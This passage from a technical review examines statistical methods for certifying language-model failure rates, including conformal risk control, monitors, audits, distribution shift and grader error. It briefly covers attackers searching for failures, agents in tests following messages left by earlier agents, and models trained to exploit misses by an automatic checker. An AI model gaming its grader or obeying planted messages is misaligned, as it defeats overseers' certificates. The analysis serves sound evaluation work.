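The third assumption, stability, matters most. High wealth is evidence that a threshold was safe in at least one round so far, and only the stability assumption extends this to the present. In the version that Khosravi and Huo deployed, certificates never expire, so the system would keep releasing answers at a certified threshold even if every answer began to fail. A second version discards all certificates on a fixed schedule and has to certify thresholds again, which takes 100 to 400 rounds each time.

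Khosravi and Huo's own data put the assumption in doubt. Over eight rounds of fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the loosest safe threshold became stricter three times, and the worsening totaled 0.40 on the scale of failure rates. They describe this as bounded drift, but eight rounds cannot show that the total would stay bounded over further rounds.

### How Conformal Selective Acting performed

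On eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, the method released between 29% and 72% of outputs at target failure rates from 5% to 25%. The failure rate among released outputs was below the target every time. Khosravi and Huo report that the running failure rate exceeded the target in none of 480 simulated streams. With a competing conformal method that reweights past examples, it exceeded the target in 142 of them.

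This count probably leaves out the start of each stream. If the first released answer fails, the running failure rate is 100%. In the main comparison, an average of about 11% of released answers failed, so several of its 80 streams should have started with a failure. Khosravi and Huo mention a burn-in of 500 rounds for the live experiments.

The live experiments fine-tuned four models between rounds and produced 10,300 new outputs. The method released at least half of the outputs in all five settings, again with no violation in 100 replications. Each replication reshuffled the same outputs and went through them up to five times, so the 100 replications provide far less independent evidence than 100 separate streams would. The targets were also loose, from 15% to 40%.

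In a third test, Khosravi and Huo reordered two benchmarks to imitate sudden shifts. The method had no violations in 160 streams, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. They still claim in their abstract that it met the target without refusing "on every cell", when under these shifts it stayed safe mostly by withholding everything.

The hospital scenario has a simpler flaw, which is that its checker could run before answers are released. The checker is a set of automatic rules about dosages, contraindications and citations, and in the one timing that Khosravi and Huo report, an automatic check took 59 millionths of a second. The hospital could block every flagged answer, which would bring the contractual failure rate to zero without any statistics. The method is useful when grades arrive only after release, for example from a clinician's review, but Khosravi and Huo leave fallible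 graders to future work.

### An adversary who strikes at the next release

Kotte built a similar monitor and tested it on the same 16 transfers between datasets, where static and adaptive thresholds had both missed a 10% target 14 times. For each threshold, his monitor keeps an anytime-valid upper bound on the average risk of the outputs above it. It then releases the outputs above the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α. The monitor had no violations on these transfers. The release rates of 65% to 97% that he reports with this result come from other, easier streams. On the transfers, the models failed on at least 40% of inputs, so the monitor must have withheld many outputs and may have withheld all of them.

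Any claim that a monitor controls the released risk under arbitrary shift, including Kotte's, is open to a simple objection. The system decides whether to release an output before it learns the grade, so an adversary who can change the data freely can make the first released output fail, and the failure rate among released outputs is then 100%.

Kotte uses this argument to prove an impossibility result for systems that see grades only for released outputs. No such system can keep the released failure rate at or below α at all times against an adversary, unless the probability that it ever releases an output is at most δ. He proposes *full feedback* as the remedy, meaning that the system also sees grades for withheld outputs. But his proof uses only the fact that each output is released before it is graded, which is still true with full feedback. An adversary's next move can't be predicted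 from earlier grades, even if they include grades for withheld outputs, so the impossibility result also applies to Kotte's own monitor.

His theorem about the monitor is still correct, because it bounds a different quantity. It bounds the average, over all past outputs above a fixed threshold, of each output's probability of failing given everything that happened before it. The bound holds against any adversary, but like a long-run guarantee, it averages present failures with past successes, so one certain failure hardly changes a long average. Suppose 10,000 outputs above a threshold have all succeeded, α is 10%, and the data then change so that 40% of outputs fail. Even if the monitor's margin were zero, the average would reach 10% only after another 3,300 outputs, about 1,300 of them failures.

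The other two theorems avoid the objection differently. Hultberg and colleagues assume i.i.d. data, which rules out the adversary, and they bound the true risk rather than the observed failure rate. Khosravi and Huo bound the observed rate, but they assume that a certified threshold stays safe, and their bound has so much slack for the first few releases that an early failure doesn't violate it. None of the three theorems guarantees that a hospital's observed failure rate will stay below 5% from the first answer, regardless of how its patients or model change.

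### Raising an alarm from released outputs alone

A hospital that sees grades only for released answers can still detect a breach soon after it begins. It reverses the bet and multiplies its wealth by 1 + κ(r − α) after each released answer, so failures now raise the wealth. Kotte proves that if every released answer has a conditional risk of at most α, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Withheld answers leave the wealth unchanged, so the hospital doesn't need their grades.

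Khosravi and Huo say that after-the-fact tests on released outputs are invalid when the model keeps changing. This objection applies to a test calibrated on an earlier version of the model, but not to Kotte's alarm, which needs no calibration because each stake is fixed before the grade it applies to.

Suppose α = 5% and released answers start to fail 20% of the time. At the best stake for that rate, about 3.2, a failure multiplies the wealth by 4 and an acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.84. The alarm at δ = 5% sounds after about 21 released answers on average, four of them failures.

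This assumes that the wealth is 1 when the failures begin. If 100 acceptable answers come first, the wealth falls to about 0.00000003, and the alarm takes about 144 answers from the start of the failures. The hospital can avoid this delay by dividing its initial stake among many possible starting times and betting each part only from its own starting time. If one thousandth of the stake starts when the failures do, the alarm takes about 71 answers, however long the good period lasted. Zhou and colleagues use the same method, taken from the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure for detecting changes.

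### Audits that choose their next case

Zhou and colleagues study auditors who look for weak spots, deciding after each grade which kind of input to test next and whether to continue. The auditor can use the resulting sample to test the hypothesis that the system meets a minimum accuracy in *every* group of inputs above a certain size, but not to estimate the average failure rate, because the sample deliberately favors hard cases. If the hypothesis is true, the auditor cannot expect to profit from a bet on any group, so a single wealth process can combine all the bets.

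They tested this on a language model that extracts social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but the rate for individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The required minimum was 83%. An auditor given the worst category in advance, and betting accordingly, would need about 17 labels on average to prove the violation at δ = 5%. The adaptive auditor had to find the weak categories first, and it learned to sample them more often. In a separate test on science questions with an artificial weakness in chemistry, an auditor given the weakness in advance needed 15 to 25 labels. The abstract's claim that 20 labels can suffice seems to depend on having this information in advance.

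Passing an audit takes longer than failing one. Zhou and colleagues define a pass as evidence that the auditor's strategy will not find a weak group within a budget of m cases. They prove that a valid test has at most a probability δ of passing a system before case m, however good the system is, because the next case might still reveal a weakness. Early stopping therefore saves labels mainly on bad systems.

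A pass also means little if the auditor is poor at finding weaknesses. In the experiments, auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a weakness. A pass supports a claim about every group only if the auditor's strategy is sure to eventually find a weak group whenever there is one, and even then only in the limit of a large budget.

### What sequential evaluation saves on benchmarks

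*CELEUS* (2026) uses confidence sequences to measure a model's average failure rate with as few labels as possible. The evaluator labels questions one at a time from a large unlabelled pool and stops when the 95% interval is at most 5 percentage points wide.

A smaller language model predicts the loss on every question in the pool. After each label, the method estimates the pool's average loss from the known losses and the predictions for the rest. It then corrects for the question just labelled by adding the prediction error divided by the probability of choosing that question. If that probability was 1 in 50, the error is multiplied by 50. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased, so the method can more often select questions where the predictions seem likely to be wrong. Better predictions narrow the interval, which remains valid even if the predictions are poor.

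Cer-Eval, an earlier method, groups similar questions and adjusts the groups as labels arrive, but its proof covers only groups fixed in advance. In a simulation, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time at the moment of stopping, compared with 2.1% for those of *CELEUS*.

The main experiments covered sentiment classification (SST-2), exam questions (MMLU) and news topics (AG News). The table gives the median number of labels and, for comparison, the number that a two-sided Hoeffding interval of the same width needs when the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance.

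| Dataset | Questions in pool | Anytime-valid, random order | *CELEUS* | Hoeffding, fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 2,952 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 2,952 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 2,952 |

*CELEUS* used 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard anytime-valid method that picks questions at random. But on all three datasets, a fixed random sample of 2,952 questions would have reached the same interval width with fewer labels than *CELEUS*, even with the crudest bound in this report and no second model. An evaluator who knows the required width in advance and doesn't need to check results early should use the fixed sample. The sequential method is worth its extra labels when the evaluator can't commit to a stopping point, for example because the budget may run out or an early result could settle the decision.

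## Checking the assumptions: shift, dependence and imperfect grading

The company certifies that at most 2.9% of outputs fail, based on 20 failures in 1,000 tested prompts. A reviewer can check the arithmetic in a minute but needs longer to check whether users send the kind of prompts that the company tested, whether the 1,000 results were independent, and whether the grader missed any failures.

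### How much unfamiliar traffic can add

Let P be the population of prompts and outputs that the company tested, and Q the population in deployment. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event A:

d_TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The mean of a loss between 0 and 1 equals the integral of the probability that the loss exceeds t, as t runs from 0 to 1. Therefore

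E_Q[r] − E_P[r] = ∫₀¹ ( Q(r > t) − P(r > t) ) dt ≤ d_TV(P, Q)

because the difference inside the integral never exceeds d_TV. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, use the general version, in which a loss between A and B can move by at most B − A times the distance.

If 2% of deployed traffic is of a kind the test never included, and the rest is unchanged, the distance is at most 2% and the company's bound rises from 2.9% to 4.9%. A larger test would not reduce the added two percentage points. To keep its promise of 3%, the company can tolerate only about 0.1% of unfamiliar traffic. The relative increase is larger for stricter certificates. A certified rate of 0.1% could become 2.1%, 21 times as high.

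The actual increase in risk is often smaller than this worst case. In the earlier example of answer sets, questions about drug interactions made up 5% of traffic and had a miss rate of 40%, compared with 3.2% for other questions. If their share rises to 20%, the distance is 15 points, so the bound allows a miss rate of up to 20%, but the actual rate is 10.5%.

The company can look for a shift by training a classifier to tell tested prompts from deployed ones. On equal numbers of each, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above (1 + d_TV)/2, so an accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least about 20%, and possibly much more. But the classifier may have found a harmless difference, such as the dates in the prompts. An accuracy of 50% doesn't rule out a shift, because a better classifier might have found one. The company still has to grade some fresh outputs to learn whether the risk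 has changed.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) replaces the total variation distance with a smaller quantity, the largest increase in the probability of releasing a wrong answer at any threshold. This quantity ignores harmless differences between domains, but estimating it requires graded examples from the new domain, and a company that has those can recalibrate instead.

### When only the mix of topics changes

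If the company knows its topics and only their shares change, it can certify each topic separately. If every topic's risk is at most α, so is the risk of any mixture.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, with a Bonferroni correction across groups. In its test on ARC Challenge questions, with a single threshold for all questions, one model's risk on a shifted mix averaged 9.9%, against a target of 10%, but exceeded the target in nearly half of the trials. A marginal guarantee permits this pattern even without shift, although the paper presents it as a failure under shift.

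A group too small to certify uses the threshold of a larger group that contains it. This avoids withholding all of the small group's answers, but leaves it with no guarantee of its own, and the risk could still rise above the target if that group's share of traffic grows.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for a change in the distribution of prompts when the distribution of right answers for each prompt stays the same. The method needs the *likelihood ratio* w(x), which is how many times more common prompt x is in deployment than in the calibration population.

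Ordinary conformal prediction treats the new case as equally likely to be any of the n+1 examples. Under covariate shift, the probability that the new case is example i is proportional to w(Xᵢ). The method therefore gives each calibration score the weight

w(Xᵢ) / ( w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x) )

and assigns the remaining weight, which belongs to the new prompt x, to a score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest value at which the scores up to that value carry a total weight of at least 1−α. With the true ratio, the marginal guarantee holds exactly as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same kind of correction for *label shift*, where the mix of right answers changes instead.

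In the drug example, a question about interactions gets a ratio of 20%/5% = 4 and any other question gets 80%/95% = 0.84. If the ratio is too large, the method has to return every possible answer. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 5%, this happens when a prompt is more than about 53 times as common in deployment as in calibration, because over 5% of the weight is then on infinity.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, with a target coverage of 90% and 5,000 random splits. An artificial shift reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 82.2%. Weighting by the true ratio raised it to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted examples carried much of the information. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

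n̂ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For 1,000 calibration questions in the drug example, n̂ is about 680.

High-probability bounds can lose much more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one kind of input and 0.99 for everything else. A bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. Yet these figures imply that that one kind makes up only about 1% of the new traffic, and by the rule of thumb the effective sample size is more than three quarters of n. The paper avoids most of this penalty by capping the ratio at a chosen level and accounting for the error the cap introduces.

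### Why estimated weights weaken the guarantee

Nobody knows the likelihood ratio for real text. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest estimating it with a classifier trained to separate calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of being new, the input's weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). In their experiment, average coverage was 91.0% with estimated weights, as good as with the true weights. But the data had only five features, and the artificial shift had exactly the form that one of their two classifiers assumes. The other classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99.

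With estimated weights, the theorem's guarantee holds for the population those weights describe, which is not quite the deployed one. If the company fits the weights on separate data and scales them to average 1, the total variation argument shows that coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error in the weights. An average error of 0.1 can lower coverage by up to 5 percentage points, which would double a permitted miss rate of 5%. The company cannot measure this error without knowing the true ratio.

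*KMM-CP* (2026) estimates weights by kernel mean matching, which makes the reweighted calibration inputs resemble the new ones on average across many features. However, the coverage theorem it relies on and the high-probability bounds in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) both assume the true ratio is known. The 2026 paper on sharp bounds extends its analysis to estimated ratios, but any such extension needs a limit on the error in the ratio.

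Weights on prompts also cannot correct for a change in the model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines filters that delete doubtful claims. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 but the deployed answers from a smaller open model, factuality could fall below the target, especially at strict targets. Some scoring methods still met the target with Qwen3-4B, but the filter lost much of its power, and these methods behaved differently with other models. A provider that swaps models should therefore calibrate again, even if its users ask the same questions.

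### Gradual drift and sudden changes

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, handle shifts whose form nobody knows. The evaluator fixes weights between 0 and 1 in advance, usually giving recent examples more weight, and uses them in the weighted threshold, with a weight of 1 for the new case. Let Z be the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new case, and Zⁱ the same sequence with example i and the new case swapped. Then

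coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ)

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of example i divided by the total weight. If the examples are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing and the loss of coverage is zero. If they are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between example i's distribution and the new case's. For a single jump between calibration and deployment, the simple argument above gives a limit half as large. The weighted bound is more useful when the calibration data themselves drift.

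If each example's weight is 0.99 times that of the next one and the population moves by 0.01 percentage points per case, the loss of coverage is at most 2 points. If the population instead changes abruptly, the loss is at most 4.9 points once 300 new cases have arrived. A decay factor of 0.9 would reduce the weight of older examples faster, but the calibration examples would have a total weight of only 9. The new case would then have 10% of the weight, so at α = 5% every set would contain every answer.

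In simulations with two abrupt changes and a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.5% of cases. Weighting raised this to 88.4% and widened the intervals by 14%. On Australian electricity data, weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%.

Farinhas and colleagues extend the method to any loss that never rises with λ, such as the overall released-failure rate. If N is the total weight of the calibration examples and R̂ their weighted average loss, the rule picks the smallest λ for which

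(N · R̂(λ) + B) / (N + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss is then at most α plus the range of the loss times the same weighted sum of distances. With a decay factor of 0.99, N is just under 99, so the term B/(N+1) alone slightly exceeds 1% and the company could not meet its 1% target even if no calibration example had failed. With a factor of 0.999 and 1,000 examples, this term falls to 0.16%, but the drift described above could add about 8 points to the expected loss.

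The evaluator chooses the weights but cannot observe the distances, so calculating the bound requires a defensible assumption about the speed of drift. The adaptive thresholds described earlier avoid that assumption, but they guarantee only a long-run average.

### C-RAG

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, made an early attempt to certify language models under shift. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant examples or documents and adds them to the prompt. Their bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1 and for every population within a chosen *Hellinger distance* H of the calibration population, where

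H² = 1 − Σ √( P(z) · Q(z) )

and the sum runs over all possible cases z. If 2% of traffic is of an entirely new kind, H is about 0.1. For an observed failure rate of 2% and unlimited data, the C-RAG bound at that distance is about 8%, compared with 4% from the total variation argument. It is higher because it also covers populations in which the known kinds of failure become more common.

The finite-sample version is much looser because it adds several safety margins together. For 20 failures in 1,000 and δ = 5%, the printed formula gives a bound of about 24% at H = 0.1 and about 15% at H = 0. The theorem is also written as if it limited the loss on a single test case with probability 1−δ, but the method behind it bounds the average loss.

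Kang and colleagues tested the bound with Llama-2-7b on four text-generation datasets, using a loss based on word overlap. They report that it remained informative up to a distance of H = 0.2, which corresponds to replacing about 8% of traffic with something new. They knew the distance because they created the shifts by reweighting test examples, but a company would have to guess it. More recent work, such as the papers on sharp bounds and on groups, gets tighter bounds by assuming more about how the population changed.

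### Ten outputs from one prompt are not ten trials

Suppose the company had tested 100 prompts and sampled ten outputs for each. If two outputs for the same prompt have correlation c, the variance of the average loss over k prompts with m outputs each is

(σ² / (km)) · (1 + (m − 1)c)

where σ² is the variance of a single loss. The km outputs are therefore worth km / (1 + (m − 1)c) independent ones. At c = 0.5, the 1,000 outputs are worth 182. For a system that fails 2% of the time, this correlation means that once one output for a prompt has failed, another has a 51% chance of failing too.

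| Test | Graded outputs | Correlation | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 10 outputs each | 1,000 | 0.1 | 526 |
| 100 prompts, 10 outputs each | 1,000 | 0.5 | 182 |
| 100 prompts, 10 outputs each | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 conversations, 20 turns each | 1,000 | 0.5 | 95 |
| 1,000 agent runs in a shared environment | 1,000 | 0.01 between all pairs | 91 |

A reviewer can look for dependence by checking which prompts produced the failures. Twenty failures spread over 20 prompts suggest a low correlation. If all 20 came from two prompts, the company has effectively seen 2 failures in 100 prompts, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 6.2% instead of 2.9%.

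With an effective number of 182 and the failure rate still at 2%, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound of about 4.7%. This is a useful estimate but not a certificate, because the formula for the effective number matches only the variance, and the company has to estimate the correlation c. The company can instead get a valid bound by treating each prompt as one example whose loss is the share of its outputs that failed. It then has 100 independent losses between 0 and 1, and the Chernoff form gives a bound of 7.5% whatever the correlation. If the company can grade 1,000 outputs, it should use 1,000 different prompts.

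Conformal methods have the same problem, since ten outputs from one prompt are not exchangeable with an output from a new prompt. Campos and colleagues go further, calling exchangeability incompatible with how most systems generate text, because each word depends on the words before it. An evaluator can avoid that objection by calibrating on whole outputs instead of single words or claims. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* treats families of problems as the exchangeable units, a sensible choice for any benchmark with several variants of the same question.

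The safe unit of analysis is the whole conversation or, for agents, the whole run. Even whole runs can influence each other, as in the AISI tests where later agents followed messages that earlier ones had left online. In the last row of the table, every run shares the same environment, and a correlation of just c = 0.01 between all pairs makes a million runs only as informative as 100 independent ones. The remedy is to give each run its own copy of the environment and clear the agent's memory between runs.

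### Failures that the grader misses

A certificate bounds the rate of outputs that the grader flags. Let s be the share of true failures that the grader catches and f the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged rate = s · R + f · (1 − R)

If the grader catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms, a bound of 2.9% on the flagged rate becomes a bound of 2.9%/0.8 = 3.6% on the true failure rate. If it catches only half, the bound is 5.8%. False alarms raise the flagged rate, so dividing by the fraction of failures caught still gives a valid bound, but a looser one.

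The company also has to estimate s. Suppose human experts have identified 50 failures and the grader caught 40 of them. With δ divided equally between the two estimates, s could be as low as 66% and the flagged rate as high as 3.1%, so the certificate rises to 4.6%. To find 50 failures by random sampling, humans would also have to review about 2,000 outputs.

Having people check a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed takes less work and doesn't require an estimate of s. If they check 300 and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate among passed outputs is 1.2%, and adding the 3.1% gives a certificate of 4.3%.

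A company can also run an automatic grader on far more outputs than people could read, then correct the result using a small sample that people have graded too. The estimate is the flagged rate in the large sample plus the average difference between the grades in the small one (human minus automatic). Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. *CELEUS*, from the previous section, uses a similar correction.

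Suppose the true failure rate is 2.5%, and an automatic grader that catches 80% of failures without false alarms has judged 100,000 outputs. Correcting its grades with 1,000 human labels gives an estimate as precise as one from about 4,700 human labels alone. If the grader also flags 2% of acceptable outputs, this gain disappears because false alarms now outnumber missed failures. Giving the automatic grades half weight restores part of the gain, making the estimate as precise as one from about 1,600 human labels alone.

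The gain for a certificate is smaller, even with no false alarms. If people find 25 failures in 1,000 outputs, Clopper–Pearson gives an upper bound of 3.5%. If the grader missed 5 of these failures and flagged 2,000 of the 100,000 outputs, the company can get a bound of 3.3% by adding separate bounds on the flagged rate and the rate of missed failures. Most of the remaining margin comes from the missed failures, and only more human labels can reduce that part.

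An estimate of s can also go out of date. Khosravi and Huo consider models that an organisation keeps training with rewards from an automatic checker. If the same checker also supplies the grades for the certificate, training rewards any failure that the checker misses. The flagged rate can then fall while the true failure rate stays the same or rises. People should therefore repeat their check of passed outputs after each round of training.

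### Attackers who search for failures

Suppose a test of 1,000 random prompts found no failures, which certifies a failure rate of at most 0.3%. If the true rate is 0.3%, an attacker with no skill who draws another 1,000 prompts from the same population has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. This follows from the equation used to calculate the bound, (1 − U)ⁿ = 5%, where U is the bound and n is the number of prompts.

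A skilled attacker does better by using prompts that the test almost never included. The total variation distance between the attacker's prompts and the tested ones can then be close to 1, which makes the bound on the shifted risk vacuous. Reweighting does not help, because the likelihood ratio has no upper limit. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a test case from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the calibration data.

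An evaluator can still certify a system against a declared list of attacks. For 100 attack templates, certifying that each one succeeds at most 1% of the time, using a Bonferroni correction with δ = 5%, requires 757 trials per template with no successful attack, or 75,700 in total. The bound still holds if an attacker switches between templates in response to earlier results, as long as each attempt is a fresh draw from one of them. However, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds could be as high as 63%.

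Security evaluations are more informative when they count an attacker's whole campaign as one trial, including all its attempts and the feedback it receives. If 59 independent campaigns by the same automated attacker, each with a budget of 100 attempts, all fail, the evaluator can certify with 95% confidence that such a campaign succeeds at most 5% of the time. The certificate does not cover an attacker with a larger budget or a better search method, because that attacker belongs to a different population.

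## Comparing the guarantees on the same data

Even when the examples come from the intended population, are independent and are graded correctly, two valid certificates based on the same 1,000 results can guarantee very different things. The table compares the main guarantees at a target of α = 5% and, where a method uses one, an error probability of δ = 5%. The sample sizes assume that no example fails, so they are minimums.

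| Guarantee | What it bounds | What the probability is over | Main assumption | Smallest useful sample | A vacuous result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on a fixed system | the risk R | the test sample | i.i.d. examples | 59 | a bound of 1 | How often does this system fail? |
| Certified release threshold | the released risk at the chosen λ | the calibration set | i.i.d. examples, thresholds fixed in advance | 59 released | no threshold passes | Which answers can we release? |
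| Marginal conformal guarantee | the expected loss on the next case | the calibration set and the next case together | exchangeable examples, a loss that never rises with strictness | 19 | a set with every answer, or no releases | How will the next case turn out, on average over calibrations? |
| High-probability conformal guarantee | the miss rate of the calibrated rule | the calibration set | i.i.d. examples | 59 | a set with every answer | How often will the sets from this calibration miss? |
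| Adaptive threshold | the share of errors in the stream | nothing, since it holds for every sequence | a grade after each round | 220 rounds for a limit of 10% | sets that alternate between everything and nothing | Will errors average out near α? |
| Anytime-valid guarantee | the risk at every sample size | the whole data stream | i.i.d. examples, or a declared limit on change | 59 for a bet at the highest stake, 138 for conformal sets | no certificate yet, or a set with every answer | Can we check and stop whenever we like? |

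An adaptive threshold never guarantees a miss rate of exactly 5%. With a step size of 0.1, it can make up to 11 more misses than the 5% target allows, so 220 rounds are enough to limit the miss rate to 10%. With a step size of 0.01, reaching the same limit takes 2,020 rounds.

A company that wants separate guarantees for several groups needs the minimum sample size in each group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies conformal risk control to the arguments that agents pass to software tools, with a separate error budget for each kind of argument. If a kind has too few examples for its budget, the method pools it with other high-risk kinds, and that kind no longer gets its own certificate.

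The same work shows why the quantity in the second column needs a precise definition. If attackers tamper with 2% of arguments and half of the attacks succeed, the violation rate over all arguments is 1%. That rate falls when attacks become rarer, even if the defence is no better. Calibrating only on attacked arguments gives a bound on the success rate of an attack that does not depend on how common attacks are.

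### What each stronger guarantee costs

Hultberg and colleagues write three of these guarantees in a common form. Each method picks the smallest threshold at which the miss rate on the calibration set is at most α − γ, and only the safety margin γ differs. For a marginal guarantee,

γ = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/n − (1−α)

For a high-probability guarantee they use a formula from Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*:

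γ = a + √( a² + 2α(1−α) ln(1/δ)/n ), where a = 4 ln(1/δ)/(3n)

The anytime-valid margin is their own and comes from the section on monitoring. The table gives all three for 1,000 calibration questions, along with an exact high-probability margin. The fourth column gives the chance that the sets from this one calibration miss more than 5% of the time, assuming i.i.d. data without ties.

| Guarantee | Margin γ (points) | Calibration misses allowed | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Informative from |
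|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10 | 49 | 48% | n = 19 |
| High-probability, exact | 1.2 | 38 | 4.3% | n = 59 |
| High-probability, Duchi's formula | 2.13 | 28 | 0.04% | n = 274 |
| Anytime-valid | 2.47 | 25 | 0.005% at n = 1,000, at most 5% over all n | n = 138 |

Unlike the guarantee in the first row, the one in the second protects the company against an unlucky calibration set, which *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls a "bad calibration event". It allows 11 fewer misses and requires i.i.d. examples instead of exchangeable ones. How much larger the answer sets become depends on the gap between the 951st and 962nd smallest scores.

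*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) derives the exact margin by using the Beta distribution to find the least cautious threshold that still meets the user's α and δ. For the company, this is the same as running ordinary conformal prediction with a nominal target of 3.9%. The correction remains valid when scores are tied, because the Beta distribution is then a lower bound on coverage (Angelopoulos et al.).

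Duchi's formula is easy to calculate, but it is far more cautious than the promised 5% requires. Below about 500 examples, its margin is even wider than the anytime-valid one, although the anytime-valid guarantee is stronger. The small gap between Duchi's margin of 2.13 points and the anytime-valid margin of 2.47 therefore understates how much allowing checks at any time widens the margin. The anytime-valid margin is about twice the exact margin of 1.2 points, and it takes about 4,900 examples to shrink to 1.2.

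The wider margin lets a company recalibrate as data arrive, with a single 5% error probability for the whole sequence of thresholds. A company that calibrates once on a fixed set of 1,000 examples doesn't benefit from this. With 10,000 examples, the choice of method matters less, because the four margins shrink to about 0.01, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 points.

Duchi points out that full conformal methods, which refit their threshold for every new case, cannot give a high-probability guarantee in general. The filter with topic-dependent thresholds from the section on generated text is a full conformal method.

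None of these margins measures how useful the company's sets are. Two rules with the same coverage can differ in how often they return a single answer and how often that answer is wrong. Zwart therefore recommends freezing the calibrated rule and measuring these rates on a separate audit sample, with a Clopper–Pearson bound for each rate chosen in advance. If the rule returns a single wrong answer for 6 of 500 audit questions, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of such questions is 2.4%. Each bound has its own 5% error probability, so a company that wants all of them to hold simultaneously has to divide δ among them.

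### Zhang and Kang's experiment

Zhang and Kang ran concentration, conformal and online methods on the same tasks and reported that the conformal bounds were the tightest. In the first test, they gave Claude Code 1,200 programming problems and counted an output as unsafe if it failed to compile, raised an exception or called a forbidden function. In the second, they gave ChatGPT-Agent web-browsing instructions and counted an output as unsafe if it leaked sensitive query details, visited an unauthorised site or broke a content policy. They set δ = 5%, held out 200 examples for the conformal method and repeated each test 20 times.

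The coding agent failed on 14.2% of outputs. The table compares the reported bounds with the values that Zhang and Kang's own formulas give for 1,200 pass/fail results, and adds two methods they did not use.

| Method | Reported bound | Recomputed bound | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.171 | 0.181 | 95.4% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.157 | 0.181 | 94.9% |
| Conformal quantile | 0.154 | 1 | 95.0% |
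| Chernoff form | – | 0.168 | – |
| Clopper–Pearson | – | 0.159 | – |

The conformal figure is the most puzzling. The conformal certificate is the 95% quantile of the calibration losses, and for pass/fail losses this quantile can only be 0 or 1. With a 14.2% failure rate it is 1, because it would be 0 only if at most 10 of the 200 calibration outputs had failed, and the expected number of failures is 28.

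Zhang and Kang say they estimated the bounds over batches of interactions, so they may have taken the quantile of batch failure rates. But for that quantile to be only 1.2 points above the mean, each batch would need about 2,300 independent outputs, nearly twice the size of the dataset. A graded loss could also produce a value such as 0.154, but they describe their labels as safe or unsafe.

The formula also has a smaller flaw. It uses the 190th smallest of 200 losses, but the standard n+1 correction requires the 191st. If no losses are tied, this lowers coverage from at least 95% to 94.5%.

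Even a correctly computed quantile would bound the next loss, whereas Zhang and Kang check whether the bound exceeds the mean risk R. As a bound on R, 0.154 is too low to be a 95% certificate, because it lies below the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is already almost as tight as a valid bound can be on pass/fail data. With 1,200 outputs, a margin of 1.2 points would cover the true risk in only about 88% of tests. If the method used just the 200 calibration outputs, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 0.19.

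The reported concentration bounds don't match their formulas either. For 1,200 examples, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of 0.039, not the reported 0.029, and the empirical Bernstein formula also gives 0.039, not the reported 0.015. For pass/fail losses, a Hoeffding margin of 0.029 requires about 2,200 examples and an empirical Bernstein margin of 0.015 requires about 6,000, so a single larger sample can't explain both differences.

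Coverage over 20 trials can only be a multiple of 5%, so the reported 95.4% must involve some averaging that the paper doesn't describe. That figure also seems too low. At a failure rate of 14.2%, Hoeffding's margin is about 3.9 standard errors whatever the sample size, so the bound should have held in practically every trial. Checking coverage also requires knowing R, which nobody observes on real tasks, and Zhang and Kang do not explain what they used in its place.

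Twenty trials would be too few in any case, because a bound that holds only 90% of the time has a 39% chance of holding in at least 19 of them. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest at least 100 random splits for checking a conformal method.

Zhang and Kang also claim that their adaptive methods reduce certified risk by 47% on average. This figure is the reduction in the margin between the bound and the observed failure rate. Averaged over both tasks, the bound was 0.144 for Hoeffding and between 0.128 and 0.132 for the other methods, a reduction of 8% to 11%.

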